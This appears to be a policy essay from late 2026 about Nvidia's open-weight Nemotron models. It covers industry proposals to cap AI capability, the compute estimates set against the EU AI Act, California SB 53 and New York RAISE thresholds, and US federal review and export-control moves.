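On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding a limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

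Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and an automatic check rewards its successes. Such training can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

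Open models also make such a limit harder to maintain. If the labs set it below what the best open model can already do, they lose customers without stopping attackers, who can download the open model instead. As open models improve, the labs therefore have to raise the limit or accept that it no longer controls what people can do.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how soon this could happen. The best closed model scored about 8 points higher than the best open one, a lead of about four months, so the top score was rising by roughly 2 points a month. If the closed labs slowed to half a point a month and open developers kept their old pace, the gap would close in a little over five months.

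Open developers would probably slow down too, because they learn from closed models. Nvidia lists material written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and computer code filtered with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet among the sources of Ultra's training data. If open models improved by only 1 point a month after the labs slowed, they would need 16 months to catch up. A slowdown could still be worthwhile, because 16 months is a long time to work on safeguards. It could last much longer only if open developers, including Chinese ones, cooperated.

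The labs would then have both a safety reason and a commercial reason to want open models restricted. Critics would be right to notice the commercial reason, but the floor would exist regardless of what the labs wanted.

The best Chinese open models are far ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron, so an agreement among labs to train less could leave out Nvidia's models for now, though it would be harder to leave out its hardware. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and labs that agreed to train less would presumably buy fewer chips. Nvidia therefore has a more direct financial reason to oppose a slowdown than to oppose limits on open weights, and Huang's advice to run as fast as possible suited that interest.

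Open weights would make one part of an agreement between labs easier to enforce, because anyone can measure an open model's perplexity on newly written text. With a closed model, outsiders have to trust the lab's figure or send an auditor. But the perplexity figure would describe only the model as released. Users could then make the model more capable with reinforcement learning, and no agreement between labs would cover them.

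### Publishing the recipe as well as the model

To improve a model in this way, users need training methods and data as well as weights. Nvidia gives away more of these than almost any other large developer, partly because of how it makes money. Catanzaro told Interconnects that "the model is not the thing that runs our business" and that the systems are. He was happy for others to use the results of expensive experiments, such as those on how to mix different kinds of training data. A closed lab that published those results would help its competitors, but Nvidia sells to many of the companies that would use them.

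Nvidia has published a recipe for every stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training. It first trained the model to predict about 20 trillion tokens of text and code, then trained it on worked examples, and then used reinforcement learning on a range of tasks. Finally, Nvidia trained more than ten specialist versions, in subjects such as programming and web search, to serve as teachers. When Ultra attempted a task, the relevant teacher scored each token it produced. Nvidia has also released many of the reinforcement learning tasks and the programs that check the answers.

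Few people could repeat the whole process. By the usual rule of thumb, the first stage alone took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion). The later stages can be cheap. Scale AI used Nvidia's free NeMo RL software to train another model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, to decline requests to profile people by traits such as religion or national origin. The training took 27 GPU-hours, cost about $186, and raised the share of these requests the model declined from 8% to 59%.

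Scale AI was making the model safer, but the software can reward any behavior its user chooses. Someone could replace the profiling requests with hacking exercises, which also have answers that a program can check. OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss on such exercises with their own tools, and it still did worse than o3. So a good training method doesn't guarantee a dangerous model, especially when the original model is weak.

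That limit may not last. Ultra's weights already look dated, but its training recipe may work on a much stronger model that another company publishes next year. A developer well behind the frontier can therefore add to what people do with models it didn't build. Recipes can also help more companies and governments train capable models of their own, and each would be another party to persuade to join any agreement to slow down.

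The same materials help people who want to make AI safer. A university can train small models with and without a particular part of Nvidia's data to see what changes. Many of the methods were already public, and Nvidia's technical report credits earlier papers for parts of the teacher system. Nvidia is harder to replace as a source of data, because few organizations publish good pretraining data at large scale. So the claim that someone else would have released the same thing anyway is weaker for Nvidia's data than for its weights. It is still unclear how much any of this helps an attacker who already has a strong open model.

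### If Nvidia stays behind the frontier

Nemotron currently trails both the closed labs' models and the best open models. If it became the best open model but still trailed the closed ones, Nvidia would still be behind the frontier, but several of these arguments would change.

| Issue | Nemotron trails the best open models, as now | Nemotron leads open models but trails closed ones |
|---|---|---|
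| Harm that Nvidia doesn't pay for | Probably small, since attackers have better models | Could be large, because Nvidia would be first to put those abilities beyond control |
| Nvidia's self-interest | A reason to discount its assurances | The same, and unpublished hazard tests matter much more |
| Replacement by Chinese models | A strong defense for weights, weaker for data | A defense only if an equal model would soon follow |
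| Closed labs' profits | Some pressure on routine work | More pressure, and more reason for labs to hurry |
| Agreements to slow down | Other developers set the floor | Nvidia sets the floor, so the labs need its cooperation |
| Recipes and data | Already spread the ability to train models | Spread it further, because the methods are better |

Of these concerns, the one about uncounted harm depends most on how good Nemotron is, at least for the weights, and the one about recipes and data depends on it least.

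Nvidia could also come to lead open models without improving Nemotron very much. This would happen if the developers now ahead of it stopped publishing, whether because they ran out of money, decided to sell their best models instead or came under new rules at home. Several Chinese companies and American ones such as Thinking Machines and Reflection would have to stop, so this is unlikely to happen all at once. But if publishing Nemotron is harmless while it is in the middle of the field, it might not be harmless a year later, even if the model has hardly changed.

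## What do current laws ask of an open release?

A law can make a company take account of harm it wouldn't otherwise pay for, such as by requiring tests before a release or imposing fines afterwards. The European Union, California and New York have passed such laws for AI models. All three apply their strictest rules to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, the total number of operations used in training. Nvidia's current models are below all of these thresholds.

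### How much computing goes into a Nemotron?

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, while California and New York use 10²⁶. The table estimates training compute for Nemotron 3 Super and Nemotron 3 Ultra from Nvidia's reported figures, using the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per training token. It also includes Nemotron-4 340B, which Nvidia released in June 2024. Despite its name, that model is not part of the Nemotron 4 family due in 2027.

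| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of EU line | Share of California and New York line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 184% | 18% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | 12 billion | 25 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 18% | 1.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 66% | 6.6% |

The figure for Ultra covers only the first stage of training, but the EU also counts later stages and the computing used to make synthetic training data. Those would have to add 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations to take Ultra over the threshold. In reinforcement learning, generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes about six, which comes to 440 billion operations per token for Ultra. Nvidia would have needed nearly 8 trillion such tokens, more than a third as many as in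 the first stage. It hasn't published a total for the later stages, which also included training the specialist teacher models. Ultra is probably below the threshold, but the margin is too small for an outsider to be sure.

The next family may well cross it. Reuters reported that Nemotron 4 would have a trillion parameters. If a tenth of them are active for each token, as in Super and Ultra, and Nvidia again uses 20 trillion tokens, training will take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. With 50 billion active parameters, it would take half that. Nvidia hasn't said how many will be active.

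### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. A developer must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements. To qualify, they must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Nemotron's OpenMDW license seems to meet these conditions. The other two requirements take less work for Nvidia than for most developers, because it already publishes much of its training data.

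A model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and can try to show that the model doesn't pose such a risk. Unless it succeeds, it must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the serious risks it finds and report serious incidents. It must also protect the model against theft, though for an open model this makes sense only until the developer publishes it.

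These rules would fill part of the gap in Nvidia's published safety work, which includes no tests of hacking or weapons skills for Ultra or Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. They would not forbid publication. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $6.5 billion for Nvidia based on its fiscal 2026 figures. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall can't remove copies people have already downloaded.

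The Act does little about people who alter an open model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they take on a developer's duties only if they use more than about a third of the original training compute. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of Nemotron 3 Super adapted for Welsh and British users with about 710 million tokens of extra training data. One pass through that data takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.003% of what Nvidia used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards can take similarly little compute. The rule spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but it leaves Nvidia as the only party the Act requires to consider misuse, and Nvidia must do so before it knows what others will change.

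### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and treats publishing weights as deployment. Developers that make such models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

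Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. An earlier version would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have stopped an open release. Lawmakers removed that ban when they brought the act close to California's law. The amended version uses California's compute and revenue thresholds, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

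Nvidia has far more revenue than these laws require, but no published Nemotron model has come near their compute threshold. A model trained on 25 trillion tokens would need about 670 billion active parameters to reach it, 12 times as many as Ultra. If an Nvidia model reached the threshold, the company would have to disclose more, and a bad test result would be embarrassing. The penalties would hardly matter, because California's maximum is $1 million per violation and Nvidia made that much operating profit about every two minutes in its latest quarter.

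### What a compute threshold misses

Regulators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training starts. But Nemotron-4 340B took ten times as many operations to train as Nemotron 3 Super, which is a much better model. If Nvidia still offers the older model in Europe, the company has until August 2027 to meet the systemic-risk duties under the EU AI Act's transition rules, while Super is exempt from those duties.

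Part of the difference comes from Super's design, which uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token. Better data and training methods reduce the number of operations further. Four-bit training makes operations cheaper but doesn't change how many are needed, so a developer that switches to it can do more training for the same money and get closer to the threshold.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California wrote its law with companies like Anthropic in mind, but most of Anthropic's new models may not need the risk summaries it requires. Anthropic publishes safety reports anyway, but state law would not require an open developer that matched those models with similar computing power to do so.

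The problem gets worse as training gets more efficient. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later, well below even the EU's threshold. If lawmakers lowered the threshold to keep up, it would also cover more and more models that are harmless by then. A falling threshold makes sense only for abilities that stay dangerous however many people have them, such as help with biological weapons.

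LawAI, a research institute, recommends using compute as a first filter, combined with tests of what models can do. The EU partly does this, since the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities, size and number of users, even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. California's technology department will recommend updates to the state's definitions each year from 2027, but it can't change them itself. None of the three laws sets a threshold for publishing a dataset or training recipe on its own, though Nvidia's datasets and recipes may help other developers more than its weights do.

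### Early access for the US government

The federal government took a different approach in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Donald Trump signed in June 2026. The order doesn't mention training compute. It creates a voluntary process in which developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. A model dangerous only in biology would not qualify on that basis. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, and it doesn't mention open weights.

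Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to require a license before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality as they logged on, so it turned the models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group. Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a company that has watched this happen to a competitor can't really refuse a "voluntary" review.

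The administration finished the framework in August but didn't publish it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers, according to the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Unnamed people briefed on White House meetings said that the framework covers only closed models and that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release (Axios, *Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Officials also told companies that they were considering adding open-weight models (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026). Nvidia employees took part in the meetings (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), but what they asked for isn't public.

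If these accounts are right, Nvidia could publish a Nemotron as capable as Fable 5 without showing it to the government, while Anthropic would be expected to submit Fable 5 itself. That is odd, because a review before release is most useful when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. Tech Brew suggests one reason for excluding open models is that a safety review achieves little if anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards. That is a good objection to testing the safeguards, but reviewers could remove them first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and test what the model could do for an attacker.

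A stronger reason is that Chinese developers wouldn't take part. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the policy consultant Joseph Hoefer told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). A review that covered open models would in practice delay only the American ones, which the administration wants more people to use.

The government might also struggle to defend a mandatory rule in court. US export controls generally don't apply to information that is already public, so officials would have to act before Nvidia published the weights. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* describes it as unclear whether weights count as constitutionally protected speech, but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent rulings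 have left the federal government only a narrow way to regulate open models.

Nvidia might not want to go to court, though. Its chip sales to China depend on licenses from the Commerce Department, the same department that acted against Anthropic. If officials privately asked Nvidia to delay a model, it would have a lot to lose by refusing. So the government probably has more influence over Nvidia's releases than the written rules give it, but outsiders can't tell when it uses that influence or on what evidence. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever an administration restricts a model, including an open one.

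### Washington wants more American open models

Federal policy has favored publishing weights for several years. In July 2024, under President Joe Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open models at that time. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It wanted the government to collect evidence about the risks, compare it with agreed warning signs, and act if the danger grew.

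The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more enthusiastic about open models than the 2024 report. It left developers to choose between open and closed release, but told agencies to create a supportive environment for open models. It recommended making it easier for start-ups and universities to get computing power, and helping small businesses adopt open models. It also argued that open models could become worldwide standards, so it mattered whether they came from America. Openness, which the 2024 report had treated mainly as a question of risks and benefits, was now also part of a contest with China.

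Chinese models have since made that contest more urgent for Congress. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, The Star reported in *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On November 20 the Republican chairmen of the House's Homeland Security Committee and select committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the results of a seven-month investigation.

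The chairmen looked closely at three companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States, and an assistant that uses them handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts each day. This is good evidence that large American companies trust Chinese models with routine work. Three examples aren't enough to establish how common this is, and the chairmen call them illustrative and say much of the use is hard to track.

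According to Bot Mutiny's summary, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one. Airbnb still needs computers to run the model, so the money it saves on the model can go to an American cloud company and the maker of that company's chips. This is how a free model is supposed to help Nvidia, even if Nvidia had no part in making it.

The chairmen don't expect the savings to last. They report that some newer Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's best models. They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to replace. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company that has downloaded a Qwen model can keep using it whatever Alibaba does next, and changing models is usually easier than replacing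 radio towers. But the chairmen are right that an altered and renamed model is harder to find than a radio. They also quote Chinese researchers who describe a strategy of cheap exports that tie customers to an "ecosystem". Nvidia built its lead with CUDA in much the same way.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) covers warnings from the chairmen, who want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. Nvidia would be an obvious supplier, but it isn't one of the best yet, since the chairmen conclude that no American open model competes on both price and performance.

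Their security evidence does not support that advice. They write that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cite public reports that someone broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, criminals are already using open models in attacks. An equally capable American model would be just as easy to alter, and hackers have no reason to care where a model comes from. American open models would reduce the risk of hidden flaws and of dependence on Beijing, but they would not reduce the risk of criminal misuse.

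### What has Nvidia asked for?

Nvidia's fullest public request is the July 2026 letter on open weights, which more than 200 organizations have now signed, including DoorDash and Nvidia's competitors AMD and Intel. The signers oppose "premature restrictions" and ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing and to invest in shared datasets, tools and tests. This would help start-ups and universities. It would also help Nvidia, because much of the computing would run on its chips and public money would pay for some of the data it now produces itself.

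The signers also want the law to protect distillation, or training one model on another's output. They accept that governments may act against unlawful copying from closed models, but they want the rules to be narrow. Nvidia has a direct interest in this because it trained Nemotron 3 Ultra partly on the output of other developers' models. The House chairmen want to punish illicit extraction, which they blame for much of China's progress. A broad rule against distillation could make Nemotron harder to build, while a narrow one aimed at fake accounts and broken contracts might not affect it.

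Huang has also opposed banning Chinese open models. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he called models such as Kimi "excellent" and wanted Americans to embrace them. The open-weights letter came out four days after reports that the administration was reviving plans for a ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Nvidia's position suggests that it wants good free models from any developer, as long as they run on its chips and not on Huawei's. If it mainly wanted people to use Nemotron, it should have welcomed a ban on Nemotron's strongest competitors. This isn't proof, because Nvidia also wants to sell chips in China and has other reasons to avoid a fight with Beijing.

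In December 2025, Huang told reporters in Washington that separate AI rules in each state would harm American innovation and national security, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. He was talking about AI laws in general, and neither California's nor New York's currently imposes any requirements on Nemotron. In a private session with House members on December 1, 2026, he again argued for open models, saying that researchers can use them to study AI safety, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models*.

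The July letter supports rigorous testing but doesn't propose requiring developers of open models to pass any test before publishing. Current law doesn't require this either for models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia is therefore asking governments to leave the law on pre-release testing roughly as it is, and most officials, at least in Washington, seem willing.
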